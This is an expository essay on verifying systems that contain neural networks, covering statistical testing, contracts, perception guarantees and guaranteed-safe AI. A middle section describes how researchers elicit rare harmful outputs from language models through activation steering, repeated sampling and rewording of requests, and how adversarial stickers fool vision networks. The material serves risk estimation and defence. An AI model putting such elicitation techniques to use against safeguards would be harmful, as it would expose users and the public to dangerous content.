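Judging safety by crash counts also means assuming that an autonomous car's crashes are as deadly as those of human drivers, who have about one death per 174 reported crashes. An autonomous car could crash half as often but mostly at full speed, because it fails to recognise some obstacle. If one in 50 of its crashes killed someone, its death rate would be 1.9 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

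Software reliability specialists had reached similar conclusions long before. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also warns that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

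### Estimating what the data have missed

Developers can estimate how much is missing from their data without knowing what it is. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a team has 10,000 independent records of unusual road situations and sorts them into kinds:

| Times the team saw a kind | Number of kinds | Number of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
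| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 or more | 60 | 9,880 |
| Total | 140 | 10,000 |

The Good-Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next record will show a kind that is not in the table. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of records, which here is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The reasoning is that if the team removes one record and looks for its kind among the other 9,999, the kind will be missing only if the team saw it once. If the team repeats this for every record, 50 of the 10,000 will have a kind that appears in no other record. The next record should therefore have about the same chance of showing a new kind.

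From this estimate, the team can expect about 50 surprises in its next 10,000 records, and it can watch whether the rate falls as the collection grows. But the same 0.5% could consist of 50 kinds with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 each or 5,000 kinds with a frequency of one in a million each. The estimate also doesn't include what failures on them would cost. If the network fails on all of them, the expected loss per unusual situation is 5 cents at 10 dollars per failure and 50,000 dollars at 10 million dollars per failure.

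The estimate also depends on how people sort the records. A team that files a horse, a deer and an ostrich under "animal" will have fewer categories with only one sighting than a team that lists each species, so its estimate will be lower from the same data. The finer list is better if the network handles ostriches differently from other animals, but the team may not know beforehand whether it does.

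### Making rare events common in a simulator

If a rare event takes too long to appear, engineers can make it appear more often and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose one drive in a million includes an overturned lorry. Engineers put one in every tenth simulated drive, which is 100,000 times too often, so they count each resulting crash as 1/100,000 of a crash. If 10,000 simulated drives produce 200 such crashes, the estimated rate is

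200 × (1/100,000) / 10,000 = 2 × 10^-7 crashes per drive.

With the lorries at their natural frequency, the engineers would need about 5 million drives to expect even one of these crashes.

The simulation shows only that the car crashes in about a fifth of its encounters with overturned lorries. The frequency of one in a million came from outside the simulation, and if the true frequency is one in 100,000, the rate of these crashes is ten times higher than estimated. The estimate is also accurate only if the simulated lorries are as hard to recognise as real ones. It omits any event that the simulator can't produce, such as a fallen tree that nobody has programmed, however many drives the engineers simulate.

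Engineers can instead search for failures, as Bak and Tran did by working backwards from aircraft collisions. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that the system never fails, and developers can study it and fix the cause. But the search doesn't show how likely the failure is. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice. It can also miss real failures by exploring the wrong kinds of input or stopping before it reaches the worst case. A search that finds nothing is therefore reassuring only if it was exhaustive, as Bak and Tran's was for the ranges it covered.

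Simulators can also supply training data. The National Academies say this is often necessary for rare, dangerous scenarios, but warn of a "sim-to-real shift", a difference between simulated and real inputs that can cause errors in use. A network trained on thousands of simulated overturned lorries may learn to rely on the simulator's shadows and then miss a real overturned lorry at dusk.

A network that is better at detecting a rare event may raise more false alarms. Suppose it detects 99% of overturned lorries and wrongly reports one in 0.1% of other pictures. If one picture in a million shows an overturned lorry, the network will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each lorry it correctly detects. Sudden braking for a lorry that isn't there can also cause a crash, so developers may have to accept some missed lorries.

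### Using evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have a record from an earlier version, or good reason to think the design is simple and correct. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a probability and update it with the test results.

For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a program has no faults, and believe that a faulty one would fail about once in 10,000 hours. The program then runs for 100,000 hours without a failure, which takes one copy about 11 years. A faulty program would have a 1 in 22,000 chance of running that long without failing, so the probability of a fault falls from 10% to about 1 in 200,000. The expected failure rate is now 5 × 10^-10 per hour, which is better than the aviation target. The test took 1/30,000 of the hours that the rule of three requires for that target.

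But if a faulty program would fail only once in a million hours, the same 100,000 hours would be weak evidence. The probability of a fault would still be 9%, and the expected failure rate would be 9 × 10^-8 per hour, about 90 times the target. The test results are identical in the two cases, so whether the expected rate meets the target depends entirely on what the engineers assumed about faults they had never seen.

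Assessors of safety-critical software sometimes reason from the possibility that a program is perfect, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a learned model is ever perfect. A module-level guarantee could help, because assessors could then be almost certain that the module never violates its specification on inputs in X. They could not be as confident that the car never crashes, because the specification may leave out a hazard such as an overturned lorry.

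An earlier version's record is weaker evidence about a retrained module than it looks, because the retrained module may be worse in rare situations, and a short test could easily miss the difference.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models are well suited to testing these methods, because researchers can run the models many thousands of times and some companies receive billions of queries a day. At a million queries a day, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million will occur once a day on average.

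A model can give different answers to the same query, so a few attempts may miss a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

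To estimate these probabilities with fewer attempts, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling:

1. Alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily.
2. Collect answers from the altered model, and have another model judge which are harmful.
3. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

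This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. The engineers with the simulated lorries needed another source for the natural frequency, but a language model computes the probability of its own answers, so the sampling weights are exact. Angell and colleagues could also keep every possible answer within the sampling range by mixing the altered model with the original. The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the judge can make mistakes. It also estimates only the risk for a given query, not how often people will send that query.

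*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) varies the query instead and needs only the model's answers. It estimates how often models produce extremely long or repetitive text by splitting a rare event into a series of likelier steps. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as long, and repeats this until some answers pass the length that counts as extreme. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of two steps and 30% of the last set pass that length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

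Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations, and their tests included two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method works best when failures develop gradually, as a long answer does. It would have little to follow if a network confidently recognised every lorry except one. The probabilities also depend on artificial prompts, which the method creates by turning random numbers into words. Eshra and colleagues caution that these probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

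Jones and colleagues tried to predict behaviour at a scale they had not tested. For a small set of queries, they measured the probability that each query produces a particular behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. They then fitted a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extended it to a larger number of queries.

On that scale, a straight line means the exponent shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^-6, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast is 10^-2.67, or 0.2%, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^-1.78, or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

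The team tested this on queries that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the settings they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the forecasts outside that range were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for such estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

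These are good results for a hard problem, but most of the tests measured the probability of one exact sentence rather than the probability of any harmful answer. The larger sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, and both came from the same source.

Extrapolation works only if the risk keeps growing in the same way beyond the data, which statisticians would call a stable tail. In the example above, suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the trick, so the line is probably fitted only to other queries and still forecasts a highest elicitation probability of 1.7% for 100,000 queries. But the trick has an 86% chance of appearing among those 100,000 queries, and the highest elicitation probability would then be at least 90%. Similarly, a line fitted to ordinary braking distances would fail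 to predict the braking distance on ice.

### When someone chooses the input

These calculations assume that inputs arrive by chance or through ordinary use, but an attacker can choose a rare input and present it repeatedly. A particular pattern of stickers that makes a network misread a stop sign might never appear by accident, but once somebody finds and prints it, the failure rate depends on how many signs they put it on.

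The National Academies report that researchers have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and other modifications. Networks have not got much above 70% accuracy on a well-known benchmark for resistance to attacks.

A low probability gives little protection to a language model either. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, someone who can ask 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it. Rewording the request may be quicker. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the target model's safeguards. For one request to a model called Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest rewording. The lower figure is uncertain because it comes from only 1,000 samples. At 19%, five attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of getting a harmful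 answer. Jones and colleagues note that their forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model, as real attackers may.

Formal proof has a clear advantage over statistical testing here because a module-level guarantee holds for every input in X, however rare it is and whoever chose it. But an attacker can choose inputs outside X. For example, a proof of local robustness may cover a change of two brightness steps in every pixel, while a sticker changes a small group of pixels by a hundred steps or more.

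## Contracts that carry a module's guarantee to the system

The best reply to the objections so far is that a proof covering only inputs in X is still useful if something else keeps the inputs in X. Engineers can write down what a module needs from the rest of the system, show that the rest provides it, and combine the results, so no single proof has to establish that the whole system is safe.

A contract is a pair of statements about one part: an assumption about what the part receives, and a guarantee about what it then delivers. Contracts combine by the assume-guarantee rule. If a part M guarantees G whenever A holds, and M's surroundings S guarantee A, then M and S together guarantee G. In symbols:

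⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ S ⟨A⟩ together imply ⟨true⟩ M ∥ S ⟨G⟩.

Here "true" stands for an assumption that always holds, and M ∥ S for the two parts running together.

The rule would have helped the designers of the car that hit a lorry because of a delayed brake command. That car stops in time if e + 20d is at most 2, where e is the distance module's error in metres and d is the delay in seconds, but the designers had bounded only e. With contracts, they would state the whole inequality as an assumption of the braking system and then share out the 2 metres:

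- The distance module's error is at most 1 metre for every input in X.
- The message queue delivers every brake command within 0.05 seconds.

Since 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2, these two guarantees discharge the assumption, meaning they show that it holds. A delay of a tenth of a second would now break the queue's contract, and its builders would have a definite limit to test. The designers could also retrain the distance module without redoing the rest of the argument, as long as the new version meets the same contract.

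Each guarantee may have its own assumptions. The distance module's contract assumes that its inputs lie in X, and the stopping-distance calculation assumes a dry road. Something has to discharge these assumptions too, and eventually they depend on the weather or the road surface, which no part of the car controls.

### When assumptions form a circle

In a closed loop, two parts often depend on each other. TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway, works best near the centre line, and the controller keeps the aircraft there if the estimates are good. Each part's guarantee is the other's assumption, so the two guarantees alone do not prove that the estimates are always good and the aircraft always stays near the line.

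Every module can meet its contract while the system still lacks the property the contracts were meant to guarantee. Suppose two programs each copy the other's output. Both meet the contract "if the other program outputs 0, this one outputs 0". But both could output 1 forever without breaking either contract, so the contracts do not show that either program will ever output 0.

The argument can work if each output depends only on earlier ones. Suppose both programs start at 0, and each copies what the other output one step earlier. Then both output 0 at the next step and, by induction, at every later step. The same induction works for the aircraft if it starts near the line and good estimates up to now keep it near the line until the next estimate arrives. If it starts somewhere else, or can drift too far between estimates, the argument fails even though both contracts are true.

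### Deriving what the network must do

The rule needs a suitable assumption A, but nobody knows beforehand what A should be for a camera network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues compute it in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. The earlier TaxiNet study used confusion matrices to describe the network's errors. This one leaves out the camera and the network, analyses only the controller and the aircraft, and lets the network's estimates take any value.

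In the simplest version, the aircraft can be in the left, centre or right zone of the taxiway and can point left, straight ahead or right. That makes nine possible estimates, and the controller responds to each by turning left, turning right or going straight on. The method then has four steps:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and mark every state in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
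2. Hide everything except the estimates, because a program on the real aircraft cannot read its true position.
3. For each sequence of estimates, work out where the aircraft might be. If it might be in a marked state, forbid the sequence.
4. Keep all the other sequences. Together they form the assumption.

This is the weakest assumption that works. Any network that meets it keeps the modelled aircraft safe, and any network that does not meet it can lead to an error. For the simple version it has seven states, which correspond to the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach from a start on the centre line:

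| Where the aircraft really is | Commands that are still safe |
|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight ahead | Any |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight on or right |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight on or left |
| Left zone, pointing straight ahead | Straight on or right |
| Left zone, pointing left | Right |
| Right zone, pointing straight ahead | Straight on or left |
| Right zone, pointing right | Left |

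The network meets this assumption as long as it avoids estimates that produce an unsafe command. For example, if the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and pointing right, three of the nine estimates are acceptable, including one that wrongly places it in the centre. This kind of specification allows harmless errors that an ordinary accuracy requirement would reject, and developers can test it on single labelled pictures.

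The assume-guarantee rule also requires a proof that the camera and the network meet the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this "infeasible", because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They therefore prove one of the rule's two conditions and state the other precisely without proving it.

TaxiNet itself would not satisfy the assumption. The model built by Păsăreanu and colleagues includes error rates measured on the same 11,108 pictures as before. At those rates, the network's first estimate leads to a right turn with probability 0.29. The aircraft is then in the right zone and pointing right, so only a left turn is safe, but the next estimate produces one with a probability of just 0.74. The chance of breaking the assumption within two steps is therefore about 8%. The zones are so wide that this figure is a poor guide to the risk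 for a real aircraft. The more important result is that, for both versions of the network they tested, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the journey got longer. A program that checks the assumption during operation could stop the aircraft in time, but it would have to do so often.

The check needs only the estimates because the modelled aircraft moves exactly as commanded, so the estimates so far are enough to work out its true position. A strong gust or a slippery patch would move a real aircraft without any command, and the check might then permit an unsafe turn.

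How this method scales depends on the number of different outputs, not the size of the network. With 101 zones instead of three, the network has 303 possible outputs, and the computer took 82 seconds to generate an assumption with 301 states.

### Bounding the errors of perception

A perception contract describes how wrong a perception module may be in each situation. For every true state x of the system, it gives a set M(x) of estimates that the module might produce. The designers also choose a set R of safe states in which the system should remain. The contract must meet two conditions:

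- Conformance: for every x in R, and in every environment that the contract covers, the module's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every x in R, the controller keeps the system in R whichever estimate in M(x) it receives.

Correctness lets us reason about a closed loop by induction. If the system starts in R, it is in R after one step, therefore after two, and so on.

For example, suppose a robot must stay within 1 metre of the centre line of a corridor. It is x metres to the right of the line, its camera module estimates this distance as y, and the controller moves it y/2 metres to the left. If the estimate is wrong by at most e metres, the robot ends up at most |x|/2 + e/2 metres from the line. This distance is at most 1 metre if e is at most 2 − |x|. The contract can therefore allow an error of 2 metres when the robot is on the line, but only 1 metre when it is 1 metre away from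 it. The taxiing Cessna needed a limit of this kind.

Checking correctness took one line of algebra. Conformance is much harder to check because it is a claim about every picture the camera could take. Researchers therefore usually fit M(x) to data and test it on more data. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, studied what happens when conformance is imperfect. They use the contract in reverse during driving. A program takes the module's estimate, lists the true states that could have produced it, picks the riskiest one in R, and gives the controller the readings for that state. If the module reports a gap of 30 metres and the true gap could be anything from 24 to 36, the car drives as if it were 24.

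Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car in R if the module conforms to the contract and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is natural when risk depends on the gap to the car ahead, since braking that is hard enough at 24 metres is also hard enough at 36. It is doubtful for steering, because a sharp left turn may save a car at the right edge of its lane but would take a car at the left edge out of the lane. One of the paper's example risk measures, distance from the lane's centre, ranks these two states as equally risky.

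The experiments used a driving simulator in which a car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Three tracks, three steering controllers and six kinds of weather made 54 scenarios. The car completed all of them safely with perfect perception, but with two real networks, one for vehicles and one for lanes, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction kept the car safe in those nine and made it safe in 33 of the other 45. Driving took an average of 2.8% longer in those 33.

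Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the module did not conform to its contract. They had learned the contract from 5,000 examples, and only 91.2% of the test data conformed to it. With one steering controller, the correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe, but with another it made only six safe. The perception networks, the weather and the learned contract were the same, so whether a broken contract led to an accident depended heavily on the controller.

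### Specifications from a verified controller

Engineers can prove both conditions of the assume-guarantee rule for networks that choose actions based on a few physical quantities instead of interpreting images. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) starts from a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are permitted in each state but not which one to take.

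Take a car that approaches a stationary lorry at v metres per second with a gap of p metres. It can brake at 8 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/16 metres to stop. Ten times a second, a network chooses between braking fully and holding its speed. The envelope is:

- Braking fully is always permitted.
- Holding speed is permitted only if p is at least v²/16 + v/10.

The extra v/10 is the distance the car covers before the next decision. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop, and it may hold its speed only if the gap is at least 27 metres.

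Suppose the gap is at least v²/16 now. If the car holds its speed when the envelope permits it, the gap shrinks by v/10 and is still at least v²/16. If the car brakes fully, the gap remains at least as long as the distance it still needs to stop. Either way, the inequality still holds at the next decision, so the car never hits the lorry, however long it drives. Engineers call such an inequality an invariant.

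This proof, which involves no network, yields a specification for one: for every p and v with p at least v²/16, the network must brake fully if p is less than v²/16 + v/10. If a verifier proves that the network meets this specification, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the car with the network. The specification concerns single decisions, like the open-loop properties of the aircraft networks, but here there is already a proof that meeting it at every decision is enough for the guarantee to hold.

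Forward methods that follow the loop step by step usually give guarantees only for a fixed number of seconds. The invariant removes that limit but makes the specification harder to verify, because most network verifiers accept only linear constraints and v² is nonlinear. Teuber and colleagues therefore approximate curves with straight segments and then check each apparent counterexample exactly.

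They applied the method to eight networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, using an envelope that other researchers had already verified. Each network handles one previous advisory and has 270 neurons. For intruders in level flight, two of the eight networks are safe with no time limit, and the proofs took 17 and 21 minutes. The other six are unsafe. For these, the tool listed every region of inputs with a dangerous output, from about 5,000 regions for one network to 49,000 for another. In one case, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb and tells the pilot to descend, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

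Even the two positive results have conditions. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks when they considered intruders that climb or descend. They also left out the advisory "clear of conflict", so the proof does not cover cases where a network wrongly gives no warning. The envelope assumes that the network receives the true positions and speeds. A car that estimates the gap with a camera would need an envelope with room for errors and a perception contract to bound those errors.

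Another of their examples is a network that steers an airship in wind. It did very well on average in simulated winds, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where an unlikely sequence of gusts could make it fail.

### Contracts with probabilities

Developers may be able to show that a perception module usually meets its contract, even if nobody can prove that it always does. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and outside assumptions in one argument. The tool gives each contract a lower bound on the probability that it holds, and a level of confidence in that bound.

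When the system needs two contracts at once, the tool adds their failure probabilities. If one holds in at least 99% of cases and the other in at least 98%, both hold in at least 97%. This union bound is valid even if the two failures have a common cause. If the evidence for each contract is independent, the confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at about 99.8%.

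The main case study is an emergency-braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. If the true distance is 20 metres and the radar, laser and camera report 20.3, 19.8 and 55, the median is 20.3, which is close to the true distance despite the camera's error. More generally, when two of the three readings are within some limit of the true distance, so is the median.

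Vin and colleagues proved this about the median, so they needed no simulations for the 35% of scenes in which both manufacturers' guarantees apply and spent all their testing time on the other 65%. By combining the proof with the tests, they showed after eight hours that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of scenes, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system without contracts. The combined method did better in 15 minutes than testing without contracts did in eight hours. In a second case study, a drone flying along a wall, contracts covered 53% of the scenes without simulation and raised the bound from 99.61% to 99.81%.

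This is a real gain in efficiency, but at 94.59% the car can still get too close in one scene out of 18. The result also depends on the sensor guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assume instead of testing. In place of a camera network, the case study uses the true distance with random noise added, so it shows how to combine evidence but not how hard it is to get evidence about a learned module. They leave the difference between simulation and reality to later work.

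A single probability can also hide large differences between conditions, such as those between the bright and dark taxiways. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore gives a module a separate contract for each situation, such as "rain at night". Each contract records an estimated success rate and a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as evidence accumulates. To get an overall figure, the method weights each situation by how often it occurs.

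They tested this on a network that detects people and vehicles in photographs taken from cars:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear weather, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall rate of 65.3% does not show that the network may miss three in four people in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are a small sample, and some may come from the same picture, but an engineer who sees this row knows where to collect more data or forbid the system's use.

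When a situation has very little data, the estimate depends mainly on the method's starting assumptions. For example, the pictures contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the network missed it. The method starts from an even chance, so after that one miss it estimates a detection rate of 33%. The estimate has a very high uncertainty, and the uncertainty is the useful part of that result. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall figure assumes the list of situations is complete and cannot reflect conditions nobody has met or thought of.

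In principle, a perception module's contract could supply the assumptions of the planning software that uses the module's output. Herd and colleagues leave this step from module to system for future work, and have so far evaluated the method only on single modules.

### How small error rates add up

A contract for a single picture can look very strong and still say nothing about an hour of driving. Suppose a module breaks its contract on one picture in 10,000, and a car processes ten pictures a second. That makes 36,000 pictures an hour, and the union bound on the probability of at least one violation is

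36,000 × 10^-4 = 3.6.

Since no probability is greater than 1, this bound is empty. If the violations are independent, the true probability is about 97%. To guarantee at most one violation in 1,000 hours, the developers would need a rate per picture of at most

10^-3 / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10^-8.

By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 108 million independent pictures without a violation, or 3,000 hours at ten pictures a second.

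But the system can stay safe even when a module violates its contract. In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, 8.8% of the test data broke the contract, and the corrected car still completed 42 of its 54 scenarios safely. The car approaching the lorry shows why. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres to stop and covers 2 metres between pictures. Suppose its designers make it brake fully, and keep braking, once it detects the lorry less than 29 metres away. If its readings are otherwise exact, it takes the first picture inside that distance at least 27 metres from the lorry. If it misses the lorry in that picture, it still has at least 25 metres to stop when it takes the next one. It crashes only if it misses the lorry in both pictures.

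The designers could therefore replace "never misses the lorry" with the weaker contract "never misses it twice in a row". If misses are independent and occur in one picture in 10,000, the probability of missing the lorry in both of two given neighbouring pictures is 10^-8. The hourly bound then falls from 3.6 to 0.00036, well below one in 1,000, without any change to the network.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, because two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same. A network that misses the lorry in one will probably miss it in the next. Suppose misses always come in runs of 100 pictures. The average is still 3.6 missed pictures an hour, but now there is only one run every 28 hours, and each run hides the lorry from the car for ten seconds. An hour without a miss is much more likely than it would be with independent misses. Someone who knows only the rate per picture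 can't distinguish this network from one whose misses are independent, although this one is far more dangerous. A useful contract for a closed loop has to limit how long errors last as well as how often they occur.

### Assumptions that nobody writes down

Contracts help only with assumptions that someone has stated. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined how well researchers state theirs. They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, which are software-controlled machines such as cars and drones. The papers contained 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions.

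Safety was the most common guarantee, though it often depended on the system's initial state. The most common assumptions were about the system's mathematical model. Assumptions about sensors and perception were "frequently underspecified", and those about neural networks were rarely explicit. The gaps in stated assumptions are therefore largest for the learned parts, where proofs are also hardest to get.

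The survey probably makes the field look better than it is, because Li and colleagues excluded papers without an obvious guarantee. They also left out research on real-time scheduling, where a reader might expect to find assumptions about delayed messages. They recommend that authors describe and test their assumptions about sensing and perception. For example, statistical tests may reveal that pictures in operation don't come from the same distribution as the training pictures, but nobody has a reason to run those tests if the assumption that they do is unstated.

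### Which premises contracts can repair

The braking module of the warehouse cart from the beginning is proved correct for speeds up to 1 metre per second, but the cart could still fail in several ways. Contracts would deal with these failures very differently.

The cart ran down a ramp and reached 1.2 metres per second, outside the verified range. This violated premise 2, a failure that contracts can repair. An envelope for the cart would need an invariant that keeps its speed within the range, and the proof would fail for a floor with a ramp. The engineers would then have to limit the speed or verify a larger range. The braking rule in an envelope also follows from the physics of stopping, so nobody has to guess which property to prove. For a module that receives camera pictures, there is no comparable way to prove that the inputs stay in X.

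For the wet floor and the worn brake pad, a contract would state the assumptions "the floor is dry" and "the brakes deliver the commanded force". Stating them does not make them true, but it does make someone responsible for them. A mechanic can measure the braking force every month, and the warehouse can keep the cart off wet floors. A contract repairs Premise 3 only where the other part is software or something with a reliable model. Elsewhere, the premise becomes a list of things to check.

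Contracts do little to support premise 1. If a technician loads the wrong weights, the contract still describes the function that the verifier examined, but the cart runs a different one. The engineers also need a check on the weights file and a proof that allows for rounding.

A contract would not have protected the foot from the sliding load either. Collisions were the only hazard on the engineers' list, so they could have combined every part correctly and proved only that the cart never hits anything. The assume-guarantee rule establishes only the system properties that engineers specify, and they had specified none about the load.

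## Whether proving the whole system removes the problem

The warehouse cart's engineers could respond to the sliding load by putting the load into the proof. They could add the floor, the ramp, the brake pads and the people nearby, and then try to prove that the cart injures nobody. A group of 17 researchers has proposed this approach for artificial intelligence in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three things:

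- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, the public decides how much risk to allow.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or limits the probability that it does not.

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification. For the cart, it would need equations of motion, a range of values for the floor's grip, and rules for how loads slide and people walk. The verifier can check each output, such as a planned route, before the cart acts on it, and doesn't have to analyse a neural network's weights.

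Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can formalise safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot formalise correctness for its object detector. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but "the car never hits a person" concerns positions and speeds, which are much easier to define. However, to prove anything about a car that steers by camera, engineers need a world model that describes the pictures the camera will take when a person is in the road, so the difficulty of describing people in pixels moves from the specification to the world model.

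The proposal allows for different strengths of each part, on numbered scales. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
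| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. But even a level 10 proof only establishes facts about a simulator if it uses a level 1 world model. Engineers can write good models by hand where they know or control the environment, as they do for aircraft controllers. For human users, economies and ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers may have to learn the model from data or have an AI system write it, so the proof about one learned module may depend on another.

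### Can a proof reach the physical world?

Critics of the programme argue that it cannot, for four reasons:

- A proof establishes facts about symbols, which here means facts about the world model.
- Those facts carry over to the world only if the model has accurate rules for everything that could cause the harm.
- Nobody has a complete set of such rules for biology, or for much of chemistry.
- Even with complete rules, a prediction needs accurate data about the starting state, such as the state of a particular human body, and nobody can measure that in enough detail.

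Nobody disputes that proofs concern symbols, and the definition of guaranteed safe AI already makes the guarantee relative to the world model. Defenders respond to the objection about incomplete rules mainly by arguing that physics is more reliable than the critics suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains. In principle, engineers could derive their models of fluids and materials from these theories, prove that each simplification is sound, and require the system to stay within conditions where the theories hold. They call this "very ambitious" and expect the calculations to be immense. They also concede in a footnote that perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that people have to infer from observation. They therefore largely accept the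 critics' point about starting data.

The demand for accurate rules is the weakest part of the critics' argument, because a vague model can support a proof if it covers everything that could really happen. For example, engineers can prove that a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops within 25 metres without modelling the rubber in its tyres, as long as they know that the brakes always slow the car by at least 8 metres per second every second.

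Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to prefer stated assumptions to unstated ones, but it does not help with an event that nobody has thought of, because nobody can state an assumption about it.

They also reply, less convincingly, that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI can carry out complicated plans with high reliability, as it does in many of the scenarios people fear most. But a planner's model only has to be accurate about its own plan, while a safety proof needs a model that is adequate for every plan the verifier might approve. An AI system can also cause harm without an accurate model, for example by driving a car into an overturned lorry.

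### When the model lacks the same events as the module

A whole-system proof replaces unstated assumptions with a world model, so its value depends mainly on whether that model is adequate. If developers build it from incomplete data, it may omit the same rare events as the module's training set.

Suppose a company has a million driving records, none of which shows an overturned lorry. It uses them to train a camera network and to fit a world model. The network mistakes an overturned lorry for a bridge, but the world model contains no overturned lorries, so the verifier correctly proves that the car never hits a lorry in the modelled world. The proof about the racing car had a similar weakness, because its model of the laser scanner left out the false gaps near shiny surfaces.

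Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include uncertainty about themselves. Developers could use a whole distribution of models, and check that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have already published. This could catch an effect that is missing from the company's records but known to somebody else. They also give a simple formula for the remaining uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

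(1 − ε)^n.

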